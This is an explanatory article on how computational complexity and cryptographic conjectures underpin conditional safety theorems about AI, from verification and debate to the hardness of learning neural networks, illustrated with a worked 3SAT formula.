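# Computational Complexity Conjectures as Assumptions in Provably Safe AI

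## What is a complexity conjecture, and why would a safety proof rest on one?

Computational complexity theory studies how much time, memory or other resources a computer needs to solve a problem. Provably safe AI is a looser term for research that seeks mathematical theorems about the safety of AI systems. Some of these theorems guarantee, for example, that a learning method will reach a good rule, that a network never gives a forbidden output, or that a weak overseer can get true answers out of a stronger system. Others are impossibility results, which show that no method of a certain kind can provide such a guarantee. Many theorems of both kinds hold only if some unproved claim of complexity theory is true, the most famous such claim being P ≠ NP.

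A complexity conjecture is an unproved claim that some class of computational problems has no efficient algorithm, or that two such classes differ. A conditional result is a theorem of the form "if this conjecture is true, then this guarantee or impossibility follows." Cryptographers have worked with conditional results for half a century. Almost every encryption scheme in daily use is secure only if some problem is hard, and nobody has proved that it is.

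### One small formula

Take three variables x, y and z, each either true or false, and the formula

φ = (x ∨ y ∨ z) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y ∨ z) ∧ (x ∨ ¬y ∨ ¬z) ∧ (¬x ∨ y ∨ ¬z)

where ∨ stands for "or", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not". Each bracket is a clause, and each clause fails for exactly one of the eight possible assignments of true and false. The clause (x ∨ y ∨ z), for instance, fails only when all three variables are false. So the four clauses exclude four assignments, and the four that survive are those with an odd number of true variables. φ is satisfiable: set x to true and the others to false, and every clause comes out true.

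3SAT is the problem of deciding whether a formula of this shape has a satisfying assignment. The formula can have any number of variables and clauses, but each clause has at most three literals (variables or negated variables). A problem in this sense is an infinite family of questions, and φ is one instance. No single instance is hard, because some program simply prints the right answer, which for φ is "yes". Complexity theorists therefore ask how an algorithm's running time grows as the instances get longer.

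An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time on inputs of length n is at most a constant times a fixed power of n, such as n² or n⁵. This is the usual formal stand-in for "efficient", and P is the class of problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves. Trying every assignment does not run in polynomial time. φ has only 8 assignments, but a formula with 300 variables has about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

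Checking whether a proposed assignment satisfies a 3SAT formula takes one pass through the clauses. NP is the class of problems whose yes-answers have short proofs that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. 3SAT is in NP because a satisfying assignment is such a proof.

Adding four clauses to φ, one to rule out each remaining satisfying assignment, gives an unsatisfiable formula, φ′, for which the answer is no. A list of all eight assignments, each with the clause it violates, proves this. The list doubles in length with each added variable, and nobody knows a method that always gives a short proof. coNP is the class of problems whose no-answers have short checkable proofs. "Is this formula unsatisfiable?" is in coNP because a single satisfying assignment proves that the answer is no. Many safety questions have this form. For "Does this system behave acceptably on every input?", one bad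 input proves that the answer is no, but a yes-answer has no obvious short proof.

PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. A typical PSPACE problem is deciding who wins a game. Suppose two players take turns setting x, y and z, one trying to make φ true and the other trying to make it false. Since φ depends only on whether the number of true variables is odd, whoever sets z wins. So "for all x and all y there is a z that makes φ true" holds, while "for all x there is a y such that φ is true for all z" fails. This shortcut doesn't work for a general formula with many variables. An algorithm can still try every sequence of moves, one at a time, storing only the current sequence and the earlier results it still needs. Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a limited judge, has the same alternating structure.

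Every problem in P is also in NP and in coNP, and every problem in either of those is in PSPACE. Nobody has proved that any two of these classes differ, not even P and PSPACE, which almost no specialist believes are equal.

### Reductions and completeness

A reduction translates one problem into another in a way that shows that an efficient solution to the second would give an efficient solution to the first. A standard example translates formulas into graphs. An independent set in a graph is a set of points with no line between any two of them. We draw a triangle for each clause of φ and label its corners with the clause's three literals. We then draw a line between any two corners with opposite labels, such as x and ¬x. The resulting graph has 12 points and 24 lines.

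Any independent set of four points in this graph contains exactly one corner from each triangle and never both a variable and its negation, so its labels describe an assignment that satisfies every clause. Conversely, every satisfying assignment yields such a set. For example, when x is true and y and z are false, one such set consists of the corners x, ¬y, x and ¬z. Building the graph takes time polynomial in the size of the formula, so a fast algorithm for independent sets would also give a fast algorithm for 3SAT.

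A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Cook, Karp and Levin showed in the early 1970s that satisfiability is NP-complete. Completeness for the other classes is defined in the same way. Unsatisfiability is coNP-complete, and the game of alternating choices is PSPACE-complete. To relate a question about AI safety to P and NP, a researcher translates each formula into an object the question is about, such as a neural network or an environment in which an agent must plan, so that answering the question also determines whether the formula is satisfiable.

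The size of the translation also matters. The graph above has three points per clause, so it grows in proportion to the formula. Some reductions square the size, which weakens any conclusion about exact running times.

### Worst cases and typical cases

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time algorithm for 3SAT fails on some formulas, but nothing follows about how common those formulas are or whether anyone will encounter one.

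φ is a good illustration of how much the choice of instances matters. Write true as 1 and false as 0, and calculate modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0. φ is then the equation x + y + z = 1. Imagine a generator that produces huge formulas entirely out of blocks like φ, each block on three of the n variables. A search through assignments could take 2ⁿ steps. Schoolbook elimination, which adds equations together to remove variables one at a time, solves the whole system in about n³ steps. On this distribution 3SAT is easy, whatever the truth about P and NP.

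Average-case hardness means hardness on typical inputs drawn from a stated distribution, and it is a stronger assumption than worst-case hardness. The two suit different safety arguments. Even if a theorem shows that verification is hard in the worst case, the networks people train may still be easy to verify. A proof that something is protected, such as a watermark or an encrypted key, needs average-case hardness, because a scheme that is hard to break only in rare cases is of little use.

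If NP were easy on average, that would also have large effects. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) recounts how it would make agnostic learning feasible. In agnostic learning, the learner must do almost as well as the best rule in a given set, even if no rule in the set fits the examples.

### Why researchers assume what they would rather prove

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Vanessa Kosoy, 2023) gives an example of a conditional result about agents. When an environment contains irreversible transitions ("traps"), approximating the best policy under uncertainty is NP-hard, even if the agent is weighing only a few deterministic hypotheses. The NP-hardness result is unconditional, but the conclusion that matters for building agents, that no efficient algorithm does the approximation, also requires assuming P ≠ NP.

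Proving P ≠ NP would remove the "if", but such a proof is far off, and circuits are the easiest way to see how far. A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of gates, each computing a function of two bits. Any polynomial-time algorithm can be converted into polynomial-size circuits, one for each input length. So a proof that 3SAT has no polynomial-size circuits would also prove P ≠ NP.

Claude Shannon showed by a counting argument that almost all functions of n bits need about 2ⁿ/n gates, as *A Variant of the VC-dimension with Applications to Depth-3 Circuits* (2021) recalls. It is hard to prove this for any particular function that someone can write down. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023), a survey, describes proving superpolynomial lower bounds for such explicit functions as the biggest challenge in the area and reports that the best known bounds are only linear in n. In 2022 the best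 known bound was 3.1n − o(n), where o(n) is a term that becomes negligible beside n as n grows. *Polynomial formulations as a barrier for reduction-based hardness proofs* (2022) reports that no better bound was known even for E^NP, a far larger class than P.

The figure for satisfiability itself is lower still. In *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT*, Yianni and Allahyar (2026) prove that any circuit for 3SAT needs about (17/7)n gates under a fixed encoding of formulas as n-bit strings. The elementary bound was n − 1. They also credit Mishra and Santhanam with a bound of 4n − O(log n) for a different function in P, and explain why such a bound does not simply carry over to 3SAT.

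Most of these records come from gate elimination. The prover sets one input bit at a time to 0 or 1, simplifies the circuit and counts the gates that drop out. If every step removes at least c gates, a circuit with n inputs must have at least roughly cn gates. Yianni and Allahyar refine the count by giving a weight of 7 to each gate that computes a parity (whether its two inputs differ, or whether they match) and 4 to every other gate, then subtracting some credits attached to the inputs. They show that some setting of an input always lowers this weighted total by at least 14. A separate algebraic argument shows that the circuit has at least about one non-parity gate per input. Raising the weight of those gates from 4 to 7 adds 3 per input, which brings the total to at least about 17 per input. Since every gate now weighs 7, the circuit has at least about 17/7 gates per input.

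Repeating the clauses of φ until there are 31, the smallest number this encoding allows, gives a string of 558 bits. For that length, the leading term of the bound is about 1,355 gates, before subtracting lower-order losses. By comparison, an exhaustive search over the 31 available variables goes through more than two billion assignments. The proved bound grows in proportion to the input, but P ≠ NP needs a bound that outgrows every power of n. Gate elimination cannot produce one, since *A Variant of the VC-dimension* notes that the technique cannot reach even 5n. Aaronson (2017), in a survey of the P versus NP problem, discusses three further barriers, relativization, algebrization and natural proofs, each of which shows that a broad family of techniques cannot separate the classes. The natural-proofs barrier is itself conditional on a cryptographic conjecture.

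P ≠ NP is still unproven, so any theorem that depends on it has to assume it, but recent work may have brought a proof closer. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic separately published AI-written proofs of Valiant's conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. VP and VNP are algebraic counterparts of P and NP, with circuits that add and multiply numbers instead of combining bits. Both companies formalised their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each logical step. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic's documentation: "No human mathematician has checked the proof." The result does not settle P versus NP, but Root.cz reports that Scott Aaronson now feels for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP may not be far away. Varun Kanade of Oxford says in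 РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* that the work may bring such a proof closer, though new approaches will probably be needed.

### The conjectures

P ≠ NP means that no polynomial-time algorithm decides 3SAT. NP ≠ coNP means that no proof system whose proofs can be checked in polynomial time has a polynomial-length refutation for every unsatisfiable formula. P ≠ PSPACE means that no polynomial-time algorithm can decide, for every formula, who wins the game of alternating choices.

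The exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999, is more exact about speed. For some constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3SAT with n variables in time O(2^(εn)). It was a working assumption in hundreds of papers, and it now appears to be false. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, describe algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic, published in October 2026, that solve 3SAT in time

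2^(O(n · log log n / √log n)).

The factor that multiplies n in this exponent tends to zero, which is enough to refute ETH, but it shrinks extremely slowly. If we ignore the hidden constant and take logarithms to base 2, the factor is still 1 at n = 2¹⁶ and has fallen only to one half at n = 2²⁵⁶. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type gain nothing on general 3SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, which is more than any computer will ever hold.

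Writers differ in how firmly they say that ETH has been refuted. Brunner and colleagues treat the refutation as a fact, while *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) says that the two preprints "claim to refute" ETH. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that OpenAI's proof has passed a check in Lean, for a time bound slightly weaker than the paper's but still sufficient to refute ETH. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT are leading an independent examination, and Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* quotes their warning that their participation is not a certification.

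Brunner and colleagues propose an older and weaker replacement, Stearns and Hunt's 1990 satisfiability hypothesis (SH). Under SH, no algorithm decides satisfiability of formulas of length L, with clauses of any width, in time O(2^(L^(1−ε))) for any constant ε > 0. They prove SH equivalent to "Weak ETH", the same statement for 3SAT with the number of variables n in place of L. The new algorithms do not contradict either hypothesis, because their exponent is larger than n^(1−ε) for every fixed ε once n is big enough.

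Most older arguments still work under SH, with slightly weaker bounds. Suppose a polynomial-time reduction turns a 3SAT formula of size s (variables plus clauses) into an instance of another problem of size about s^b. Then, if SH is true, no algorithm solves that problem on instances of size N in time 2^(O(N^(1/b−ε))), for any ε > 0. For independent sets, as with the triangles drawn from φ, b = 1 and the bound is nearly exponential. A reduction that squares the size has b = 2 and gives a bound of roughly 2^√N. A theorem about verification or planning that relied on ETH can therefore usually keep its conclusion with a slightly smaller exponent, unless it needs to separate running times whose exponents differ only by logarithmic factors.

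The unique games conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns approximation. In a unique game, each point of a network gets one of k colours, and each line carries a rule under which the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. With two colours, for example, a rule could be "x + y = 1 modulo 2". If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find by guessing the colour of one point, following the rules outward, and trying another guess if they clash. The conjecture concerns networks where a few rules must fail. Under the conjecture, for every ε > 0 there is a number of colours k for which it is NP-hard to distinguish networks where some colouring obeys at least a 1 − ε share of the rules from networks where no colouring obeys more than an ε share. According to *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018), a proof would establish the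 best algorithm for every problem of satisfying as many constraints as possible. Khot, Minzer, Safra and others had by then come about halfway to a proof.

The remaining conjectures belong to cryptography, and all of them concern typical instances.

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. More precisely, it is a polynomial-time computable function f such that, for random x of length n, every randomised polynomial-time algorithm given f(x) has only a negligible probability of finding an input with the same output. A probability is negligible if, for every constant c, it is smaller than 1/n^c once n is large enough. The conjecture is that such a function exists. Multiplying two large primes is a popular candidate, since nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product.

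Learning parity with noise (LPN) starts from equations like φ. The values (x, y, z) form a secret string of bits, and an equation such as x + y + z = 1 is one clue about it. With enough correct clues, elimination recovers the secret. In LPN, however, each clue is wrong with some probability η. Elimination adds equations together, so the errors accumulate. At η = 0.1, the sum of ten clues is wrong about 45 per cent of the time, almost as often as a random guess. The conjecture is that, for a random secret s of n bits and a constant η between 0 and ½, no polynomial-time algorithm recovers s with non-negligible probability from random vectors a together with a·s + e modulo 2, where e is 1 with probability η and otherwise 0.

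Learning with errors (LWE) is the version with larger numbers. The secret s is a vector of whole numbers modulo q. Each clue is a random vector a together with a·s + e modulo q, where e is a small random error, usually from a bell-shaped distribution. The conjecture is that, for suitable choices of q and the error size, no polynomial-time classical or quantum algorithm recovers s with non-negligible probability. Factoring can't substitute for LWE here because a large quantum computer could factor quickly.

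Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) concerns programs, represented here as circuits. The conjecture is that there is an efficient randomised procedure O that rewrites any circuit without changing its behaviour, such that for any two circuits C₀ and C₁ of equal size and identical behaviour, no polynomial-time observer can tell O(C₀) from O(C₁) with more than negligible advantage. For example, φ takes eleven two-input gates, eight for the "or"s and three for the "and"s. A circuit that adds x, y and z modulo 2 takes two, and adding nine idle gates makes it the same size as φ. The two circuits behave identically, but anyone can tell them apart by looking. If the conjecture is true, nobody with ordinary computing power can tell from the rewritten circuit whether it began as φ or as the adder.

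### Which conjecture implies which

The known implications, from stronger to weaker, are these:

- ETH ⇒ SH ⇒ P ≠ NP ⇒ P ≠ PSPACE
- NP ≠ coNP ⇒ P ≠ NP
- LWE ⇒ one-way functions ⇒ P ≠ NP
- LPN ⇒ one-way functions

Most of these implications take only a line or two to prove. A polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability would beat the bound in SH, so SH implies P ≠ NP. Swapping the yes and no answers of an efficient algorithm for a problem gives an efficient algorithm for its complement, so P = NP would imply NP = coNP. PSPACE contains NP, so P = PSPACE would imply P = NP. For LPN and LWE, let f be the function that takes the secret, the random vectors and the errors and outputs the finished clues. f is easy to compute, and anyone who could invert it would learn the secret.

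If one-way functions exist, then P ≠ NP. The proof uses the fact that a fast test for satisfiability can also be used to find a satisfying assignment, one variable at a time. In φ, setting x to true leaves a formula equivalent to y = z, which passes the test. Setting y to true as well leaves a formula that still passes, but only z = true satisfies it. Finding a full assignment takes one test per variable. Deciding whether a function f has an input that begins with given bits and produces a given output is a problem in NP. So if P = NP, the same procedure inverts every efficiently computable function bit by bit, and there are no one-way functions.

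Nobody has proved the converse, that P ≠ NP implies one-way functions exist. One-way functions require problems that are hard for typical instances under some distribution, whereas P ≠ NP guarantees only that some instances are hard, and these may be very rare. They also require a way to produce those typical hard instances together with their solutions. It is therefore consistent with present knowledge that P ≠ NP and yet all public cryptography is breakable. Russell Impagliazzo described the possible combinations as five imagined "worlds". Even if someone proved P ≠ NP, every safety result that relies on LWE or on one-way functions would remain as conditional as before.

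iO and unique games sit outside the list. If P = NP, iO exists for a dull reason: an efficient algorithm could find the smallest circuit with a given behaviour (the first in alphabetical order, in case of a tie) and output that, so that two equivalent circuits would always come out the same. iO is therefore no source of hardness alone. Combined with a slightly strengthened form of P ≠ NP, it does yield one-way functions. Unique games is similar. It is a claim that something is NP-hard, and it turns into a claim about running time only when someone adds P ≠ NP.

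### What a conditional proof is worth

Kosoy argues that a safety theorem can be useful even if it rests on an unproved assumption. She wants a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents because it would let researchers build models in which they can prove that a design is aligned or unaligned, or at least state rigorous and well-supported conjectures, as cryptographers do. She grants that such a proof does not bring absolute confidence, but it reduces the question to how confident one is in the model's assumptions. The alternative is a sequence of heuristic steps, any of which may be wrong or contain an unstated assumption.

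In her view, experiments alone do not fill the gap, because without a theory it is hard to know how results will carry over to new domains, scales, architectures and algorithms.

Uncertainty about assumptions multiplies just as uncertainty about heuristics does. Ten independent assumptions, each 95 per cent likely to be true, have only about a 60 per cent chance of all being true, even if a proof connects them. The advantage Kosoy points to is that the assumptions are written down, so people can attack them one at a time. This matters a good deal for a complexity conjecture, because mathematicians with no stake in AI have been attacking it for decades. (How strongly their failure to refute it supports the conjecture is discussed later, and ETH gives reason for caution.) Writing assumptions down also lets many proofs use the same conjecture, so new evidence about it applies to all of them.

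Kosoy adds a caveat at least as important as her argument: people will have to verify meticulously that the assumptions of an alignment proof hold in the actual implementation, just as a provably secure protocol does not protect a user who picks a birthday as a password. She expects this to require knowledge from fields outside computer science, such as physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology. Suppose a theorem about oversight assumes both LWE and that human judges make independent errors. Cryptographers can help assess the first assumption but not the second, which is probably where the proof would fail. NDTV's account of the VP ≠ VNP proofs includes a smaller example of this problem. Lean checks that a proof establishes the statements in its formal files, but somebody still has to make sure that those statements match the claims in the paper.

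The comparison with cryptography is also weaker than it looks, because cryptographers choose keys at random from the distribution for which the problem is supposed to be hard. The weights of a trained network come from training on data, not from such a distribution. So when a theorem shows that an inspection task is hard for worst-case networks, or for networks that an adversary has built on purpose, we still need empirical evidence that the result applies to the networks companies deploy. Often nobody has provided that evidence.

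### What the UK AI Security Institute asks for

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has published an agenda for this kind of work. *Computational Complexity Theory* seeks formal guarantees and impossibility results for scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems by people or weaker systems that cannot judge the answers directly. AISI wants to know when an oversight method has desirable equilibria, when it is provably impossible, and how to bound its error. Debate has the longest list of problems. One is to prove that an exponential-time step in a recent protocol is unavoidable, or to find natural assumptions that allow a polynomial-time version. Other topics include tests of whether pieces of evidence are independent, games between a powerful prover and a limited verifier, definitions of honesty weaker than correctness, ways to stop a system exploiting its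 free choice among equally good answers, and defences against backdoors (hidden triggers that change a system's behaviour). AISI also asks whether the known hardness results on backdoors would change for models that consist of a small circuit calling heuristic functions, since most encryption needs large circuits. The last group of problems concerns machine-checkable heuristic arguments and includes the no-coincidence conjecture, which formalises the idea that striking mathematical coincidences have reasons.

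The table pairs each conjecture with a relevant safety question. "Hinders" means that the conjecture, if true, limits what developers or overseers can do, and "helps" means that it gives them something they could not otherwise have.

| Conjecture | Safety question | Does hardness help or hinder? |
|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | Can an agent plan near-optimally when some mistakes are irreversible? Can anyone efficiently verify a network on every input? | Hinders |
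| NP ≠ coNP | Does every network that never misbehaves have a short, checkable proof of the fact? | Hinders |
| P ≠ PSPACE | Can a limited judge of a debate settle questions that the judge could not settle alone? | Neither directly; if P = PSPACE, the judge would not need the debate |
| ETH (apparently refuted) and its replacement SH | How long must exact planning or verification take in the worst case? | Hinders |
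| Unique games, together with P ≠ NP | How close to the best solution can an efficient method get when constraints conflict? | Hinders |
| One-way functions | Can someone plant a trigger that no tester will find? Can developers authenticate models and their outputs? | Both: the same hardness hides triggers and protects keys |
| LPN | Can a learner be sure to find a simple rule in noisy examples? | Hinders learning; helps where it serves as a basis for cryptography |
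| LWE | Can a learner be sure to find a rule that a small network could express? Can encryption hold against quantum computers? | Both |
| iO, together with one-way functions | Can a defender with the full code of a program find or neutralise what it conceals? | Hinders inspection; helps anyone with a legitimate secret to keep inside a program |

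## What can a learning algorithm not be guaranteed to learn?

A learning algorithm takes labelled examples and returns a rule for labelling new ones. The standard definition of success is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A target function f, unknown to the learner, labels the data. It belongs to a fixed class, such as all functions computed by circuits of some small size. Each example consists of an input x, drawn at random from some distribution, and its label f(x). The learner also receives an allowed error ε and an allowed failure probability δ. It PAC-learns the class if, for every target in the class and every distribution, with probability at least 1 − δ it returns a hypothesis h that mislabels a fresh input from the same distribution with probability at most ε. An efficient learner does this in time polynomial in the input length,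 the size of the target, 1/ε and 1/δ. The hypothesis can take any form that is quick to evaluate.

A PAC guarantee allows errors on rare inputs and no longer holds when the input distribution changes. AISI's *Learning Theory*, another part of the institute's research agenda, treats many alignment failures as learning failures of this sort, in which a model achieves low training loss but acts unsafely in a different setting. The theorems below show that, if certain cryptographic conjectures are true, no efficient algorithm achieves even a PAC guarantee for some quite simple classes.

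### Enough examples, too little time

For a finite class, a crude learner always works in principle. It tests every function in the class against the examples and returns one that fits them all. A function with error above ε fits a single random example with probability below 1 − ε, and fits m of them with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). If the class has N functions, the chance that any bad one survives is below N · e^(−εm). This is at most δ once

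m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Now let the class be a pseudorandom function family, with one function F_k for each 128-bit key k. Each function maps 128 bits to a single bit. F_k is easy to compute with the key, but no efficient observer without the key can tell it from a random function, even by querying it at inputs the observer chooses. One output bit of AES, the standard cipher, is a plausible candidate. The class has N = 2¹²⁸ functions, so ln N ≈ 88.7. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives (88.7 + 4.6)/0.1 ≈ 933, so 934 examples are enough.

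The examples are easy to obtain, but trying all 2¹²⁸ keys would take about ten trillion years, even at a billion billion keys per second. To do better, a learner would have to find a pattern in the labels, which no efficient learner can do if F_k is secure.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an efficient learner L did succeed. From 934 uniformly random inputs and their labels, it returns with probability at least 0.99 a hypothesis with error at most 0.1. We can use L to build an observer that breaks F_k. The observer has query access to a function g, which is either F_k for a random key or a function whose every output is a separate coin flip. It proceeds as follows:

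1. Pick 934 random inputs and query g on each.
2. Run L on the results to get a hypothesis h.
3. Pick one more random input x*, query g on it, and compare the answer with h(x*).
4. Guess "keyed" if the two agree and "random" if they differ.

If g is F_k, they agree with probability at least 0.99 × 0.9 ≈ 0.89. If g is random, then g(x*) is a coin flip that L has no information about, so they agree with probability ½, unless x* repeats one of the first 934 inputs, which happens with probability at most 934/2¹²⁸. The observer outputs "keyed" 39 percentage points more often for F_k than for a random function. It is efficient because it does little more than run L once. But no efficient observer can have such an advantage if F_k is pseudorandom, so L does not exist.

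The same argument rules out much less accurate learners. A hypothesis that is right with probability ½ + γ gives the observer an advantage of about γ, so no efficient learner beats chance by more than a negligible amount. The argument does not depend on the form of h, so a cleverer representation would not help. Letting L choose its own inputs would not help either, because the observer picks x* afterwards. The theorem applies only to keys whose length grows without limit. For 128-bit keys, the corresponding claim is that nobody has an attack much faster than trying keys one by one.

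### From ciphers to small neural networks

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed in the 1980s how to build pseudorandom functions from any one-way function. Kearns and Valiant recount in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* that, as a result, no efficient learner can learn all circuits of some polynomial size if one-way functions exist. This leaves open whether simpler classes are also hard to learn. Polynomial-size circuits can compute anything an efficient program can, and a researcher who wants to prove something about a learned safety rule might well settle for a simpler class.

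In a 1994 paper, Kearns and Valiant looked for the simplest functions that are still unlearnable and found them in public-key encryption. Anyone can encrypt messages with the published key, so an eavesdropper can produce as many ciphertext-message pairs as she likes. Each pair is a correctly labelled example of the decryption function. Decryption also has a small circuit, since the intended recipient runs it. If the eavesdropper could learn it from examples, she could read everyone's messages. By choosing suitable encryption schemes and simplifying the decryption step, Kearns and Valiant extended this argument to Boolean formulas, finite automata (machines with a fixed number of internal states) and shallow circuits of threshold gates, which they describe as simplified neural networks.

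Finite automata are easier to learn when the learner can ask for the label of any input. An efficient algorithm from 1987 learns them by asking for labels and for counterexamples to its guesses. For several richer classes, *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* shows that label queries do not remove the hardness. The proof uses encryption that stays secure even when an attacker can have other messages decrypted.

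Modern networks are made of ReLU units, which output a weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and 0 otherwise. To show that such networks are hard to learn, *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (Daniely and Vardi, 2021) starts from a generator that stretches a short random seed into a much longer string. The generator is local, meaning that each output bit depends on a fixed number of seed bits. Applebaum and Lovett proposed a candidate in which each output bit is the parity of some seed bits added, modulo 2, to the majority vote of some others. Under their conjecture, 10 bits in the parity and 73 in the vote are enough to stretch n bits securely to n². A seed of 1,000 bits would then yield a million output bits, each depending on 83 seed bits.

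This becomes a learning problem when the list of 83 positions is the input and the resulting output bit is the label. Once the seed is fixed, the labelling rule is simple enough for a small network to compute. A learner that could predict the labels could also distinguish the generator's output from coin flips, as in the argument for F_k.

The inputs in that problem are discrete, but researchers often study networks whose inputs are Gaussian, meaning lists of independent numbers drawn from a bell curve. Daniely and Vardi extended the hardness result to Gaussian inputs. They give each bit a random size and a sign that records whether it was 1 or 0, so that (1, 0, 0) might become (0.8, −1.3, −0.2). If the bits are random, the result is exactly Gaussian. A network can recover the bits with a steep but continuous approximation to the sign function, which fails only for numbers close to zero.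 Another part of the network, which does not depend on the secret, detects those numbers and forces the output to 0. Anyone with examples of the discrete problem can therefore convert them into examples of the Gaussian one, so an algorithm that learned the network would also solve the discrete problem.

*Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) improved this conversion so that it adds only one hidden layer. It replaced the local generators with learning with rounding (LWR), a relative of LWE. LWE adds a random error to each clue, whereas LWR rounds the exact value of a·s modulo q to a coarser scale, so that 47 might become 50. The rounding makes the label a fixed function of the input, as PAC learning without noise requires. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proves that learning a network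 with a single hidden layer is hard when the labels are noisy, even if the noise is only a small, random Gaussian error.

| Source | Conjecture | What no efficient learner can learn | Inputs and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Valiant | Inverting RSA, factoring certain products of two primes, or recognising squares modulo such products is hard | Boolean formulas, finite automata, constant-depth threshold circuits | Examples from an arbitrary distribution |
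| Angluin | The same | Boolean formulas, constant-depth threshold circuits, unions of automata | Examples and label queries |
| Daniely and Vardi | Local pseudorandom generators with polynomial stretch exist | ReLU networks with one hidden layer, once the number of hidden units grows at all with the input length | Examples from an arbitrary distribution |
| Daniely and Vardi | The same | ReLU networks of depth 3 | Gaussian examples |
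| Chen and colleagues | LWR with a polynomial modulus is hard, even for slightly more than polynomial time | ReLU networks with two hidden layers | Gaussian examples without noise |
| Chen and colleagues | LWE, or the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, a conjecture about modular exponentiation | ReLU networks of some constant depth | Label queries at any point |
| *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* | A continuous version of LWE | ReLU networks with one hidden layer | Gaussian examples with small Gaussian noise |

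(What Daniely and Vardi call depth 3, Chen and colleagues count as three hidden layers.)

The rows that rest on LWE and its relatives, unlike the first two, should hold even against a large quantum computer. The row about label queries is probably the most relevant to AI oversight, because an auditor who can run a model on any input but cannot see inside it is in the same position as the learner in that row. If LWE is hard, no efficient method lets the auditor accurately reconstruct every network the theorem covers, however the auditor chooses the queries. An efficient method does exist for networks with one hidden layer, so the obstacle appears somewhere between that depth and the constant depth in the theorem.

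### Why P ≠ NP may not be enough

All the conjectures in the table are about typical instances, and each is stronger than P ≠ NP. Basing the hardness of learning on P ≠ NP alone would be better, and researchers have done this for learners that must return a hypothesis of a prescribed form. For example, learning formulas with two "and" terms joined by "or", such as (x ∧ y) ∨ (¬x ∧ z), is NP-hard if the learner must answer with a formula of that form.

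But every such formula can also be written as an "and" of clauses with at most two literals each. The one above equals (x ∨ z) ∧ (¬x ∨ y) ∧ (y ∨ z). A learner allowed to answer in this form can start with all two-literal clauses and remove each one that a positive example violates, which takes polynomial time. The NP-hardness came from the required form of the answer. For safety we mostly care whether a system predicts correctly, so we need hardness results that hold whatever form the answer takes.

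Applebaum, Barak and Xiao's *On Basing Lower-Bounds for Learning on Worst-Case Assumptions* gives reasons to doubt that P ≠ NP can be used to prove that no efficient algorithm PAC-learns all polynomial-size circuits. The existence of one-way functions implies this hardness result, which in turn implies P ≠ NP. The natural way to derive the result from P ≠ NP is to reduce 3SAT to learning. The reduction would turn each formula into a small program that generates labelled examples from random bits, such that some small circuit accounts for the labels exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

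Suppose such a reduction exists but one-way functions do not. Given an input x, we can then run the generating program backwards, looking for random bits that would have produced x, and read off the label the program attaches to it. This predicts the labels well without learning the circuit behind them. The reduction works the same way whether the predictions come from this method or from a real learning algorithm, so it will still give the right answer about the formula. Given the reduction, the absence of one-way functions would therefore be enough to give us an efficient algorithm for satisfiability on typical instances.

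So a reduction of this kind would show that if satisfiability is hard for typical instances, one-way functions exist. Cryptographers have looked for a proof of this implication for decades. Applebaum and colleagues prove versions of it for reductions that query the learner in a constant number of rounds. They also show that the simplest kind of reduction, which translates each formula into a single learning problem, would imply that the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The hierarchy is a series of classes above NP, built from games like the one in the previous section but with a fixed number of moves, and most specialists believe that its levels are all different.

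Reductions that adapt their questions over many rounds have not been ruled out, and neither have proofs that use no reduction. No one could show outright that P ≠ NP fails to imply hardness of learning, because if one-way functions exist, learning is hard anyway and the implication is trivially true. For now, though, proving that some small network is unlearnable requires a cryptographic conjecture.

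### Parity, and a limit that needs no conjecture

Restricting a learner to statistical queries makes it possible to prove hardness without any unproven assumptions. In each query, the learner submits a function of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average over the distribution, accurate to within a tolerance τ. It never receives individual examples. Many practical methods work like this. For example, ordinary gradient descent adjusts a network using averages over the data.

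Such learners fail on parity functions. A parity function labels each input with the sum, modulo 2, of a secret subset of its n bits. The formula φ from the previous section is the case where all three bits are in the subset. On uniformly random inputs, any two different parity functions agree exactly half the time, so they are uncorrelated. Only the correlation between the query and the labels carries information about the secret. With labels written as +1 and −1, the squares of a single query's correlations with all 2ⁿ parity functions add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² functions can have a correlation larger than τ. The same uninformative answer is accurate enough for all the others, so each query eliminates at most 1/τ² candidates.

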